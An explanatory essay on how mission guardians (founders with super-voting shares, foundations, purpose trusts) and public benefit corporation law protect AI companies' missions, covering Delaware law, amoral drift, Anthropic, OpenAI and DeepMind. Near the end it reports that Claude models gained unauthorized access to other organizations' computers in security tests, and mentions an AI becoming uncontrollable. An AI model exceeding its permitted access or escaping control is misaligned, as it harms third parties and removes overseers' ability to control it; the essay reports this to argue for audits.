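# Mission guardians in AI companies: how founders, foundations and trusts protect a mission from commercial pressure

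## Who controls a company, and what a stated mission binds it to

Several companies that build advanced AI, including OpenAI and Anthropic, describe their purpose as benefiting humanity. They also raise money from investors who expect a profit. These aims are often compatible, but sometimes they conflict. Suppose a company has a new model ready for release, but its safety researchers want another year of testing, and the company would lose its lead over competitors if it waited. Who can insist on the delay, and who can overrule them?

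A mission guardian is a named person or body that has legal power over a company and the job of keeping it to its stated mission. A safety team with that job is not a guardian if the chief executive can overrule it or close it down. Nor is a large investor who has the power but no particular reason to use it for the mission. People who argue for guardians want the same person or body to have both the power and the job, because good intentions tend to weaken under commercial pressure. How much protection a guardian gives depends on its insulation, which is the degree to which investors cannot remove, pay or overrule it.

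A mission guardian gets its power over a company by being a stockholder, director or officer, or by choosing the people who are, because company law has no separate office for a guardian.

### From stockholders to the chief executive

Most large American companies have their legal home in Delaware, as Anthropic noted in its 2023 account of its own governance, so Delaware's rules are the ones to know. Stockholders elect the directors. The directors, acting together as a board, manage the business or oversee the people who manage it, and they hire and fire the chief executive. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, the holders of a majority of the voting shares can remove any director, or the whole board, without giving a reason. (If the company staggers its directors' terms, stockholders normally need a cause.)

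Stockholders also vote on some major transactions, but they cannot order a company to release a product or hold one back. According to the law textbook on Open Casebook, the board has the authority to run the business, although many people think stockholders do. In the example, the board can order the year's delay even if the chief executive wants to launch, and it can replace a chief executive who refuses. Stockholders who dislike the delay have to elect directors who will end it. Whoever can elect and remove most of the board therefore has the final say, even without attending any meetings about the model.

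Most guardians are similarly removed from company decisions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an Anthropic policy, since rewritten, under which the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether to deploy a model. If they decided to proceed, they told the board and the company's trust before deploying it. The trust's strongest power was choosing directors.

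Directors owe fiduciary duties, the legal obligations of someone who manages something on another's behalf. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* describes two. The duty of loyalty requires directors to act in good faith for the corporation and its stockholders and to set aside their personal interests. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves properly before they decide. The business judgment rule gives boards a great deal of discretion. Under this rule, a court will not second-guess a decision, even one that turns out badly, if a majority of the directors have no conflict of interest and the board acts carefully and in good faith.

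Directors' discretion is limited, though, because in an ordinary corporation they must aim to benefit the stockholders. In *Drakes Landing Associates L.P. vs Tilden Park Capital Management L.P*, Vice Chancellor Cook (2026) of Delaware's Court of Chancery restated the principle that directors seek to maximize the company's long-term value for its stockholders and may consider others' interests only as a means to that end.

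An ordinary board could probably still vote for the year's delay. Its directors would argue that a dangerous product invites lawsuits, regulation and lost customers, and a court would be unlikely to disagree. But they could not safely concede that the delay would leave stockholders poorer even in the long run and choose it anyway for the public's sake. The law therefore restricts ordinary boards less than people often suppose, and much of the pressure on directors comes from elsewhere. As Anthropic pointed out, only stockholders, who have money at stake, can elect, remove or sue directors, and companies often pay directors in stock.

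### Separating votes from money

An ordinary share carries economic rights and control rights. Economic rights entitle the holder to part of the profits, and to part of the proceeds if somebody buys the company. Control rights are the legal power to elect and remove directors or to block major decisions. A company can give these rights to different holders, though people tend to think of them as one thing, ownership.

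Delaware law makes it easy for a company to sell investors a claim on its profits and leave the choice of directors to somebody else. Section 151(a) of the Delaware Code lets a company issue classes of stock with full, limited or no voting rights. Under section 141, the charter, the company's founding document, may give one class the right to elect particular directors, and then only that class can remove them without cause. Control can also come from a contract with stockholders, which section 122(18) allows despite the general rule that the board manages the business. Three kinds of guardian use these tools.

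**A founder with super-voting shares.** A super-voting share carries a much larger fraction of a company's votes than of its value. In a company with 100 million shares, for example, a founder might hold 10 million that carry ten votes each, while every other share carries one. The founder would then have a tenth of the economic interest and about 53% of the votes, enough to elect the board in an ordinary election. The founder owns those votes, so investors cannot take them away. But a super-voting share does not oblige its holder to vote for the mission, and a founder who loses interest in the mission, or comes to interpret it differently, keeps every vote.

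Under **foundation ownership**, a foundation or charity that has no owners of its own controls a business. It does so through shares or special rights to appoint directors, and it is insulated because nobody can buy a controlling stake in the foundation. *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?* (2025) gives the example of OpenAI in 2019, when a nonprofit parent directed a for-profit subsidiary that was legally obliged to pursue the parent's mission. Many foundation boards choose their own successors, which keeps investors out but also leaves few people able to correct a board that does its job badly.

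The trustees of a purpose trust manage property to achieve a purpose, as Morley, Berger and Simmerman explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, whereas the trustees of an ordinary trust hold it for named beneficiaries, such as a family's children. A trust has power over a company only through what its trustees hold. At Anthropic, they hold a special class of shares that lets them elect directors and carries very little economic value. Because a purpose trust has no beneficiaries to complain, it also needs somebody to hold the trustees to their task. Delaware's statute allows the trust's documents to specify who may do so.

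Of the three, the founder has the clearest power and the loosest duty. Foundations and purpose trusts have a written purpose, but their power over the company depends on the shares and contracts that support it. Section 151(a) also lets a charter make voting powers depend on outside events, including a decision by another person or body. A company can therefore create a guardian whose powers grow over time or end on a vote. For example, a termination clause, which some authors call a "kill switch", lets a large majority of shareholders abolish the guardian.

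### What the public benefit corporation form adds

Besides setting who makes decisions, a company can change the goals its directors must pursue by becoming a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit form that Delaware introduced in 2013.

Section 362 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires a PBC to name one or more specific public benefits in its charter. Anthropic's charter, for example, commits it to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Section 365(a) requires the board to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the charter. The statute does not rank or weight these three, so a board could favor safety in one decision and revenue in the next and satisfy the section both times.

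Courts have little room to object, because section 365(b) contains a safe harbor. It treats directors as having done their duty if their decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Under section 365(c), owning the company's stock does not by itself make a PBC director's balancing decision conflicted, unless it would in an ordinary corporation. A director who stands to gain a good deal from an early launch through their stock can therefore still count as disinterested when voting on it.

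If a PBC's board orders the year's delay and an investor sues over the lost lead, the directors can answer that they studied the question, had no conflict of interest and reached a view that a sensible person could hold. They should win. If the board instead releases the model at once and a stockholder sues on behalf of the mission, the directors can give the same answer and should win again. The PBC form protects directors whether or not they choose the mission, though protecting those who do is a real gain over ordinary company law.

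The second lawsuit is also hard to bring. Under section 365(b), directors owe no duty to members of the public on account of their interest in the public benefit. Under section 367, plaintiffs who want to enforce the balancing duty must together own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if it is listed on a national stock exchange, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. At a company worth $100 billion, they would need $2 billion of stock if it is private but only $2 million if it is listed, so far more stockholders could sue after a listing. Even then, only stockholders can sue, and most who do want money.

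Directors may not have to pay anything even if a stockholder wins. Delaware lets a company's charter shield directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty. Under Section 365(c), a failure to balance does not count as disloyalty if there is no conflict of interest, unless the charter provides otherwise. Before 2020, this rule applied only if a company wrote it into its charter. Delaware General Assembly's *Chapter 256*, which revised the PBC rules that year, made it the default.

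Delaware also requires little disclosure. A PBC must report to its stockholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but section 366 lets the company decide whether to publish the report or submit to an outside standard. Many other states require third-party evaluations, public annual reports and a director or officer responsible for the benefit, according to Goodwin's *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware’s Status* (2020). Such a director or officer comes closer to a guardian than anything Delaware requires, since its statute makes the post optional.

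### The first court ruling

For thirteen years no Delaware court ruled directly on what PBC directors owe. Cook's July 2026 decision was the first, according to Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues (2026) in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*. It concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students. In January 2025 MPower urgently needed cash to meet a condition of its existing debts. Two investment funds already held about a quarter of its stock and nearly $109 million of its debt. They offered new financing on terms that would turn the old debt into shares and raise their combined stake to nearly 85%.

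According to the complaint, which the court had to accept at that stage, stockholders with more than half of the shares objected and asked for a vote but never got one. A committee of three independent directors approved the deal in March 2025. The deal let the funds appoint seven directors between them and required MPower to get their consent to issue stock, merge, change its corporate documents, or hire and fire managers.

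The objecting stockholders sued over the committee's handling of the sale. When directors of an ordinary corporation sell control, they must seek the best price reasonably available, a rule known as Revlon after a 1986 case. Cook held that PBC directors have no such duty, because a duty to maximize price is incompatible with their duty to balance competing interests. He dismissed the case because the plaintiffs had not pleaded facts that could defeat the safe harbor, so he did not decide whether courts should examine a PBC's sale more closely than its everyday decisions.

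Simmerman and colleagues, who are lawyers at a firm that advises on PBCs, conclude that an informed and disinterested board with a rational purpose should have significant protection and flexibility. The case seems to support that conclusion, which helps a board that wants to turn down the highest bidder for the sake of the mission. But the plaintiffs complained mainly about money and did not challenge the board's balancing as a whole, so the ruling gives little idea of what would happen to directors who ignored the public benefit. A stockholder could plausibly argue that a board which never discussed the mission had not made an informed decision, but that argument is untested.

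MPower's status as a public benefit corporation also did not prevent control of the company from shifting. The company kept its mission of helping students, but two of its lenders gained the right to appoint seven of the directors who would weigh that mission against returns.

### Dropping the mission

A PBC can give up its status by amending its charter. Until 2020 this required approval from holders of two-thirds of the outstanding voting stock. The 2020 act repealed that requirement, so a simple majority of the outstanding shares is now enough (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2020). An ordinary corporation needs the same vote to become a PBC.

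A company can make its charter harder to amend. Under section 242, in the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock* subchapter, a charter may require a larger vote for amendments, and stockholders can then remove that requirement only by the same larger vote. A class of shares also votes separately on any amendment that would harm its special rights, which makes it harder for other stockholders to remove a guardian's shares from the charter.

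According to the textbook on Open Casebook, however, stockholders cannot start a charter amendment themselves; the directors must propose it. In a company without a guardian, this is a modest obstacle, because a determined majority can replace the directors and then vote for the amendment. If a guardian elects most of the board and other stockholders cannot remove those directors at will, the proposal may never reach a vote.

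## Why a mission erodes without a protector

A company can abandon its mission without amending its charter by gradually basing more of its decisions on revenue, investor returns or competition. This is called commercial drift, and it often happens without anyone deciding to drop the mission. Advocates of mission guardians expect it in any company that depends heavily on outside money, as most developers of advanced AI do.

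### How the pressure builds

The most capable AI systems cost more to develop than most founders or donors can pay. OpenAI started as a nonprofit that ran on donations. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, reports that its founders came to believe they could not compete without much more capital, so they added for-profit companies that could sell equity. Anthropic raised $7 billion in about a year, mostly from Amazon and Google, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* (2024). It still spent $2.8 billion more in 2024 than it took in, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). A company that spends more than it takes in has to keep raising money from investors, and each time it has to offer them something they want.

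Usually it offers shares with votes. Suppose the founders hold 60% of a company's shares, every share carries one vote, and the company raises money four times. Each time it issues new shares that make up 20% of the enlarged total. The founders sell nothing, but every round leaves them with four-fifths of their previous percentage, so their votes fall to 48%, 38.4%, 30.7% and finally 24.6%. They lose their majority in the first round. By the end, the investors from the four rounds together hold 59% and can elect the whole board without them. The founders may hardly mind, because 24.6% of a company worth $10 billion is worth about forty times as much as 60% of a company worth $100 million. (If their shares carried ten votes each, they would still have about 77% of the votes after the fourth round, which is why founders who want to keep control ask for super-voting shares.)

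Investors in private companies often get a place on the board long before they have a majority. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out that venture capitalists, who buy into young companies, tend to take board seats and work closely with managers. These investors spread their money over many companies in the hope that one or two will succeed enormously, so they have a reason to encourage risky strategies. Even Anthropic, when it set up its trust in 2023, created a board seat to be filled by investors in its funding round at the time and in later rounds.

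Employees come to share the investors' interests too. A young company rarely has the cash to match the salaries that AI researchers can get elsewhere, so it pays them partly in equity. Employees who receive only a salary have reason to prefer a cautious strategy, since they might lose their jobs if a reckless one failed and would gain little if it succeeded. Equity weakens that reason by giving them a share of the gains. In February 2024 OpenAI arranged for employees to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. Employees who had kept their shares had seen them nearly triple in value on paper, and would have had a good deal to lose from a long delay.

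Competitors add to the cost of delay. If a company holds back a model for a year and its rival does not, it loses customers, and investors will probably value it at less when it next needs money. The founders can then lose more control, because the company has to sell a larger stake to raise the same amount. A company that investors value at $8 billion before they invest can raise $2 billion by selling them a 20% stake. At a valuation of $4 billion, it would have to sell them a third.

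Founders also leave. According to TIME, Dario Amodei wrote most of OpenAI's charter, which commits the company to developing powerful AI safely. By 2021 he and the six other people who founded Anthropic had left OpenAI, and other people were interpreting the charter. Employees who care most about a mission may also be the first to resign when the company strays from it. Jan Leike, one of two leaders of OpenAI's safety work who quit in May 2024, said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Each departure leaves fewer people inside the company to object to the next change.

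The changes that erode a mission tend to look small. Suppose a company starts out testing each new model for twelve months, then cuts the testing time by a tenth with every release because a competitor is close behind. After seven cuts it tests for less than six months, though nobody proposed halving the tests and anyone who objected was arguing about a matter of weeks. A manager who compares each decision only with the previous one will find little to worry about. Somebody has to compare it with the original promise, and a guardian with a written purpose has a reason to do so.

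The steps in this argument don't require bad intentions, but none is certain. Super-voting shares can stop the dilution of votes, and a company that covers its own costs can refuse investors more easily. Anthropic's revenue rose roughly 14-fold in a year, according to The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026). Such growth weakens the first step of the argument, but earlier investors keep their votes and the employees' shares become more valuable.

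### Amoral drift

The investors discussed so far have wanted only money. In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, the economists Hart and Zingales (2017) argued that a company can lose its mission even if most of its stockholders care about the mission.

Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales dispute Milton Friedman's 1970 argument that companies should make as much money as they can within the law and ordinary ethics, and leave other social problems to individuals and governments. They accept it for charity, because stockholders can give away their profits as easily as the company can. But they reject it when the same activity produces both the profit and the harm, and individuals cannot cheaply undo the harm. For example, stockholders who worry about mass shootings may do better to stop a shop from selling high-capacity magazines than to spend its profits on campaigns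 for gun control.

In their model, a company chooses between a clean action and a dirty one that earns more but damages other people. A stockholder gives that damage a weight, λ, between 0 for someone who ignores it and 1 for someone who counts it in full. The stockholder votes for the clean action if

profit from clean > profit from dirty − λ × damage.

Hart and Zingales give the example of a clean action that earns $100 and a dirty one that earns $150 but causes $60 of pollution damage. A stockholder will give up the extra $50 of profit to prevent the damage only if they give a dollar of damage more than 5/6 of the weight they give a dollar of profit.

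Such a stockholder may nevertheless sell to a bidder who intends to choose the dirty action. Suppose a company's shares are worth 100 each while it keeps its mission. A bidder who would drop the mission offers 102 for any share, however many holders accept. If the bidder gets more than half of the shares, it will force out the remaining holders at 101. Suppose also that every holder bears a moral cost of 10 if the sale succeeds, because they dislike what will happen to the company. Each of them then faces these results:

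| | The bid fails | The bid succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| The holder sells | 102 | 102 − 10 = 92 |
| The holder refuses | 100 | 101 − 10 = 91 |

A shareholder does better by selling, by 2 if the bid fails and by 1 if it succeeds. Someone with a tiny fraction of the shares has almost no influence over the outcome, so refusing to sell would mean losing money for almost no effect. All the shareholders reason this way and sell, so each ends up with 92 instead of 100. They would have rejected the bid in a vote, because a vote matters only when it decides the result, and a shareholder with the deciding vote would choose 100 over 92.

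Hart and Zingales call this tendency "amoral drift". The example follows their model closely, provided that the company is worth more than 102 a share to the bidder, who would otherwise lose money. In their model, though, stockholders weigh damage only when they feel responsible for a decision, and they stop minding it once the decision is over. The sellers therefore do well, finishing with 102 each, while the damage falls on other people. The figure of 92 assumes that stockholders still mind the damage after they sell. In both cases the company drops its mission although its stockholders would have voted to keep it.

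The result also depends on how people reason morally. Someone who asks what would happen if everybody acted as they do would refuse the offer, because an extra 2 does not make up for a moral cost of 10. Hart and Zingales acknowledge this, but note that people who always reasoned this way would also never shirk at work or overcharge for a used car. The bid can also fail if the bidder promises to buy only when more than half of the shares come in, because holders who expect it to fail can then safely keep theirs.

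Well-meaning bidders will not buy the dirty company in the earlier example and clean it up. They would have to pay its stockholders at least $150 for a business that would then earn $100, and each person who cares about the pollution would rather somebody else took the loss. In an unrestricted takeover market, companies therefore move from clean to dirty far more easily than back.

Few American companies face such a market today, and Hart and Zingales themselves describe it as "a thing of the past". Delaware's courts have made it very hard to force out the remaining holders at a price well below the offer, and shareholders feel less pressure to sell as the two prices get closer. Boards can also adopt a poison pill, which makes a hostile purchase so expensive that the bidder must in effect win a vote first. Hart and Zingales think some drift continues because many directors and fund managers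 wrongly believe that they have a legal duty to maximize the share price. Fund managers' beliefs matter a great deal because institutions held 60% of listed shares by 2017, while households held only 27%, down from 80% when Friedman wrote.

The bid example is therefore best read as an explanation of how a group can lose something its members value, not as a forecast of how an AI company will change hands. OpenAI and Anthropic both developed as private companies with a limited number of large investors, and no hostile bidder could simply buy up their shares.

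Roberto Tallarita, a professor at Harvard Law School, applied the idea more broadly after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and then took him back. In *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023), Tallarita argues from the episode that a company serious about a social purpose has to limit the power of its executives as well as its investors, and that even an inventive structure will struggle to contain the profit motive. He wrote that a watertight design might be possible, but that so far "no corporate planner has come up with one" (quoted in Board Agenda, *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance*, 2023).

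Matteo Gatti explained two of Tallarita's reasons in a 2024 review for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship. First, a rival can hire a company's staff. Microsoft was ready to employ Altman and his colleagues directly, which would have given it much of what made OpenAI valuable without paying OpenAI's stockholders or accepting its rules. Second, investors choose where to put their money. If one company forbids itself to put profit first and another leaves the matter vague, the second will attract more capital. The strict company could then keep its promise and still lose its influence over the technology. This kind of drift happens across the industry and can't be seen by watching only the strict company.

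### The case for a disinterested guardian

Anthropic said in 2023 that public benefit and commercial success do not conflict in most of its daily decisions and often support each other. It needs revenue to build the advanced models its safety researchers work on, and it can influence other companies only if it keeps up with them. According to Semafor, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has also argued that businesses want models they can understand and control.

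The difficulty comes from harms to people who have no dealings with the company, which economists call externalities. Customers, employees and suppliers can demand better terms or go elsewhere, but the public can't. Anthropic expected AI to create unusually large externalities, including threats to national security and even to humanity, and thought that laws and social norms had not caught up.

A company's owners might accept such a risk because they would bear only a small part of the damage. Suppose a company worth $100 billion could add $10 billion to its value by releasing a model now, but with a 1% chance of a disaster that would bankrupt the company and do $2 trillion of damage to other people. The expected damage to others is $20 billion, twice the gain. But stockholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, so their expected loss is only about $1 billion, and the release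 leaves them about $9 billion better off on average. If the possible accident were small enough for the company to pay for in full, stockholders' interests would be much closer to the public's.

A public benefit corporation's directors may put the public first, but stockholders normally choose them, so they have little reason to. The people who designed Anthropic's governance therefore wanted trustees with no financial stake in the company to choose most of its directors. They hoped these directors would take extreme risks seriously, for instance by giving managers an incentive to test for catastrophic dangers before trying to be first to market. They did not expect the trustees to run the business or approve ordinary products.

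Guardians are one of several tools for protecting a mission. *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (Weiss, 2026) also includes OpenAI's former caps on what investors and employees could earn, and its legal rule that managers put safety before profit. A cap reduces the reward for taking a risk, whoever sits on the board, but it also makes the shares less attractive, which makes it harder to raise capital. A guardian leaves investors' returns uncapped but requires them to give up some control.

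The argument seems strongest for rare decisions that could do very large harm to people outside the company. It is much weaker for ordinary decisions, where a trustee with no stake in the company may know less than its managers. It also establishes only that stockholders should not choose every director, not that disinterested trustees would choose better ones.

### Would committed leaders be enough?

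One argument against having a guardian is that leaders who believe in a company's mission can protect it themselves. They know the technology, can act quickly, and do not have to persuade a committee of outsiders. In Hart and Zingales's model, a founder who controls the company and gives enough weight to the damage from a dirty action chooses the clean one.

A founder can protect the mission only while they control the company and believe in the mission. Repeated fundraising can take away that control, and a fortune in shares may change that belief without the founder fully noticing. Investors and employees cannot easily tell whether new evidence changed a leader's mind or the leader found a convenient reason to change it. A leader with enough votes to resist investors already has a guardian's power, which leaves the question of who could stop that leader from misusing it.

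Hart and Zingales prefer to let stockholders vote on broad company policy. Unlike a takeover bid, a vote makes people act as though the outcome depends on them. Some investors do seem to care about more than profit. *The New Corporate Governance*, a later paper by the two economists, describes a dramatic increase in stockholders' pressure on companies over environmental and social issues, sometimes for actions that may lower the share price.

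They are also doubtful about entrenched boards that choose like-minded successors. Such boards usually work well in charitable foundations, which mostly decide which causes to support. But a business has to be run efficiently, and a board that nobody can remove may protect incompetent managers. Anyone who proposes a guardian has to address this risk, usually by limiting the guardian's role to choosing directors or making a few important decisions.

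Voting also has a weakness when the stakes are high. In the invented example of the $2 trillion disaster, the release would earn stockholders about $9 billion and expose others to $20 billion of expected damage. The typical stockholder would vote against it only if they gave strangers' losses at least 45% of the weight they gave their own money. Some people may be that generous, but a company cannot count on it from investors who bought its shares for their returns. Stockholders would also need to know about the risk, and a company might not want to publish the details of a dangerous capability before a vote.

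### Pressure from competitors, customers and suppliers

A guardian can stop investors from replacing the board, but it cannot stop a competitor from launching a product or make customers wait. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may have defended themselves against the wrong people. It calls employees and suppliers "superstakeholders" when they own a large interest in a company's future profits and the company cannot do without their work or services. Unhappy investors can sell their shares, but a research team that leaves takes the company's expertise with it. Suppliers of computing power have similar leverage. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers.

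This objection is largely right, and a guardian that notices the problem only in a crisis will probably lose. Its best opportunity comes earlier, when the board decides how to pay staff and whether to depend on a single supplier. The chapter suggests giving employees more shares if the company meets safety goals and fewer if it has accidents. It also discusses two kinds of debt that could replace some equity. One is forgiven if the company meets its social goals. The other carries low interest but converts into shares if the founders abandon the mission, diluting the existing owners.

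Each of these arrangements needs somebody to judge whether the company has kept its promises. A board that is itself drifting from the mission would be a poor judge, so the chapter, though critical of guardians, recommends an outside referee similar to Anthropic's trust. Safety is also hard to measure, and some dangers may appear only after employees have received their shares, usually after about three years. Few investors may want to buy debt that pays them less when a company behaves well.

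Competition between companies is harder to deal with, though Hart and Zingales show that it does not always discourage good behavior. To put numbers on their argument, suppose a company can make ten units of a product for 6 each with a dirty method or 8 each with a clean one. At a market price of 10, the dirty method earns 40 and the clean one 20, so choosing clean costs the owners 20. If competition drives the price down to 7, the dirty method earns 10 and the clean one loses money. Owners who want to avoid harm would now close the company, which costs them only 10, so they are less tempted to do harm because it is less profitable.

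Closing a company may do little for its mission, however. Hart and Zingales acknowledge that managers and workers may care above all about the company's survival. They also describe a market with two companies, in which the cleaner one loses its customers to a dirty rival that may do even more damage. They leave open whether it is acceptable to do harm because somebody else would otherwise do it. An AI company's guardian faces this problem when it considers a delay. It may reasonably decide that continuing to compete gives the company more influence over safety, but that reasoning can justify almost any concession, and a guardian that always accepts it would give the mission little protection.

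### Guardians who do too little

The legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, describe this worry as the standard critique of guardians who choose their own successors. Guardians usually gain nothing personally by defending the mission, while founders, investors and employees with shares press them constantly to give way. The guardians may also rely on the company's managers for information and want to stay on good terms with them. They can be completely honest and still conclude, each time, that the present dispute is not worth a public fight. (Fried and Reiter agree that guardians may do too little, but argue that they may also do too much and harm both investors and the mission.)

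Taking away a guardian's financial stake removes a reason to favor profit but doesn't give the guardian a reason to do the job well. Tallarita makes a similar point about directors. He thinks companies need to encourage them to pursue the social goal, because independence from investors and executives isn't enough. Companies could perhaps do this by letting outsiders examine directors' decisions or by designing incentives for them. He would also pay close attention to "cognitive distance", the gap between how AI developers and outsiders see the technology's risks. A board of AI experts may have too little of it, as may a board of conventional business people.

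Lawsuits offer limited help against a passive guardian. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* notes that stockholders might sue trustees who cost them money, but would be unlikely to sue trustees who allow a dangerous and profitable strategy. According to the chapter's account of research on foundation-owned companies, these companies seem to do well when the foundation's directors think of themselves as something like owners and keep some separation from the managers of the business. Short terms and frequent departures make directors less likely to develop that sense of ownership.

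A guardian's power to remove directors may protect the mission even if it is never used, because directors who know that the guardian cares about testing have a reason to insist on it before a dispute begins. This possibility makes guardians hard to assess from outside, since a guardian whose influence prevents every problem and one who never looks for problems can both go years without a public disagreement. It would be easier to tell them apart if guardians published their reasons for important decisions, including decisions not to intervene.

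### Laws and audits instead of guardians

Perhaps governments should protect the public from AI companies, as they do from dangerous factories and reckless banks. Tallarita warned that company governance cannot replace public control of catastrophic risks. A company's last safeguard is someone's right to decide what happens in a situation that no contract covers. But if an AI system has become uncontrollable, the board may be unable to switch it off even if it still has the right to. Tallarita therefore called for legal controls like those on nuclear proliferation and biological hazards.

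The law can also make every competitor within its reach delay a release, which no guardian can do. A company that delays alone may lose its market, but it loses much less when a general rule makes its competitors wait too. A public regulator is also accountable, at least indirectly, to the people a disaster would harm, while trustees who select one another are accountable to very few people.

One proposal of this kind would build on the rules for listed companies. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires managers to assess their company's internal controls over financial reporting, and many listed companies must also have an independent auditor check those controls. An opinion article in The Korea Times in November 2026 proposed similar oversight and audits for the most important AI safety controls, and argued that investors have good reason to want them. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, writes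 more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code. In four incidents during external security tests, Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computers.

Such audits would probably improve on a company's own assurances. Anthropic plans to spend at least $1 billion over five years on a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture to expand independent AI assessment, which may increase the number of qualified auditors. But securities law exists mainly to protect investors, who can lose no more than the value of their shares. Investors have good reason to want protection from a scandal or a lawsuit, and less reason to pay to prevent the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else. An auditor who confirms that a company followed its testing procedure may also have no say in whether the procedure is strict enough or whether the model should go on sale.

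More generally, Hart and Zingales are not confident that governments make good rules, and some duties are hard to write down in advance. A legislator can require a company to run a particular test, but it is much harder to require sound judgment about a result that nobody expected. Legislation is also slow. Morley and colleagues, who helped design Anthropic's trust as the company's lawyers, said its founders were responding to the lack of outside laws and norms for AI. In mid-2024 Gatti still regarded the European Union's AI Act as the only stringent regulation.

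Few people on either side want to rely on one method alone. Strine (2025), in *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future*, takes lessons from the history of earlier technologies that could both improve lives and cause massive harm, and applies them to both government rules and companies' internal governance. Tallarita allows that good corporate governance can help "in the transitional phase", before governments take on the task. A guardian would then matter most while companies are already building dangerous systems and the law does not yet specify when they must stop. Investors, employees and competitors also have the most to gain from going ahead during that period.

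## Founder control at Google, Meta and xAI

Founders who hold enough super-voting shares can protect a company's mission without a foundation or a trust. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold such shares at Google's parent company, Alphabet. Mark Zuckerberg holds them at Meta, and Elon Musk holds them at SpaceX, the rocket company that now owns his AI developer, xAI. Few people in business are freer than these four to put a mission ahead of profit, so their companies are a good test of whether founders do so.

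### The case for a founder in control

Committed leaders know their technology and can act quickly, and super-voting shares let them resist investors. If safety researchers want another year to test a finished model, a founder with most of the votes can order the delay that day, and investors who dislike it can sell their shares but cannot replace the founder. The founder may also care about the mission more than anyone a committee could appoint, since it may be why the company exists.

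Google's founders made a similar argument in 2004, when the company first sold shares to the public. In the *Founders' IPO Letter*, which Page wrote for himself and Brin, he argued that companies too often sacrifice long-term opportunities to meet quarterly expectations. He said Google would fund projects with a 10% chance of earning a billion dollars over the long term. Such a project earns $100 million on average but fails nine times out of ten, so a manager who expects investors to focus on the next few quarters has good reason to avoid it.

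Google therefore sold Class A shares with one vote each to the public, while many existing holders kept Class B shares with ten. Page, Brin and Eric Schmidt, then the chief executive, would have 37.6% of the votes after the listing, and Google's executives and directors together would have 61.4%. Page expected the founders' control to grow as shares changed hands. He still defended the arrangement in Google's *2011 Founders' Letter*, explaining that it was meant to keep the management team in control and free to think about the long term.

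Page presented Google's two classes of shares as a protection for the public too. Google had "a responsibility to the world", he wrote, and the share structure would help ensure it met that responsibility. This is close to the role of a mission guardian, but the founders took on no legal duty to perform it.

He also believed that Google's shareholders would be better off in the long run, even though the company might forgo some short-term gains to do good. He did not say what the founders would do if doing good permanently reduced the value of the shares. Google was an ordinary corporation, whose directors must aim at long-term value for stockholders, so it could hardly have promised to do good at a permanent loss to them.

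### DeepMind's search for independence

In 2014, Google bought DeepMind, an AI laboratory in London, and promised its founders an ethics board to oversee how Google used their technology. The founders then spent years seeking more independence. According to The Verge Today, which summarized a Wall Street Journal report by Parmy Olson, they suggested giving DeepMind the legal structure of a nonprofit because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they were researching. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) mentions another of their proposals, a partial spinout that would have made the laboratory a more separate company.

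Google ended the talks in April 2021. It told DeepMind that independence did not make sense after Google had put so much money into the laboratory, according to press coverage quoted in a later forum post, *DeepMind and Google Brain are merging*. An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead, Singh reported.

DeepMind's leaders had no legal power to insist on stronger protection, because Google owned the company and could choose its directors and replace its managers. A promise of an ethics board might have supported a breach of contract claim if the sale agreement was specific enough. But a board that can only review and advise is not a mission guardian, and one made up mostly of the owner's executives gives little protection against the owner.

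They did have informal leverage, because they could resign and many of their researchers might have followed. This may explain why Google negotiated for so long. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, also seems to have had much freedom to choose projects. He reportedly turned down a joint venture that OpenAI offered around 2019, and gave little priority to a project that would have applied AI to financial trading. But a manager has such influence only while the owner values his work.

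The best time for DeepMind's founders to secure a legal right was 2014, before they sold the company to Google. They could have asked for a special class of DeepMind shares that let the holders elect some of its directors and that Google could not cancel without their consent. Google might have refused or paid less for the company. By 2021, the founders were asking Google to give up control it had already bought, and they had little to offer in return.

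Google deserves some credit for covering DeepMind's large losses for years. A company more worried about the next quarter might have closed the laboratory or made it sell products much earlier, so DeepMind's research probably benefited from the patience that Page had promised investors. Google was much less willing to share control, perhaps because a founder who sees himself as the company's guardian sees little need for another one.

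Page and Brin gave up their executive posts in 2019 but kept their super-voting shares. Much of the case for founder control depends on the founder's day-to-day knowledge of the company and ability to make quick decisions, so it is weaker for founders who have left management.

Google later merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined group. The merger gave him more influence over Google's AI but made separating DeepMind from Google much harder, since DeepMind's staff and projects were no longer distinct from the rest of the company's.

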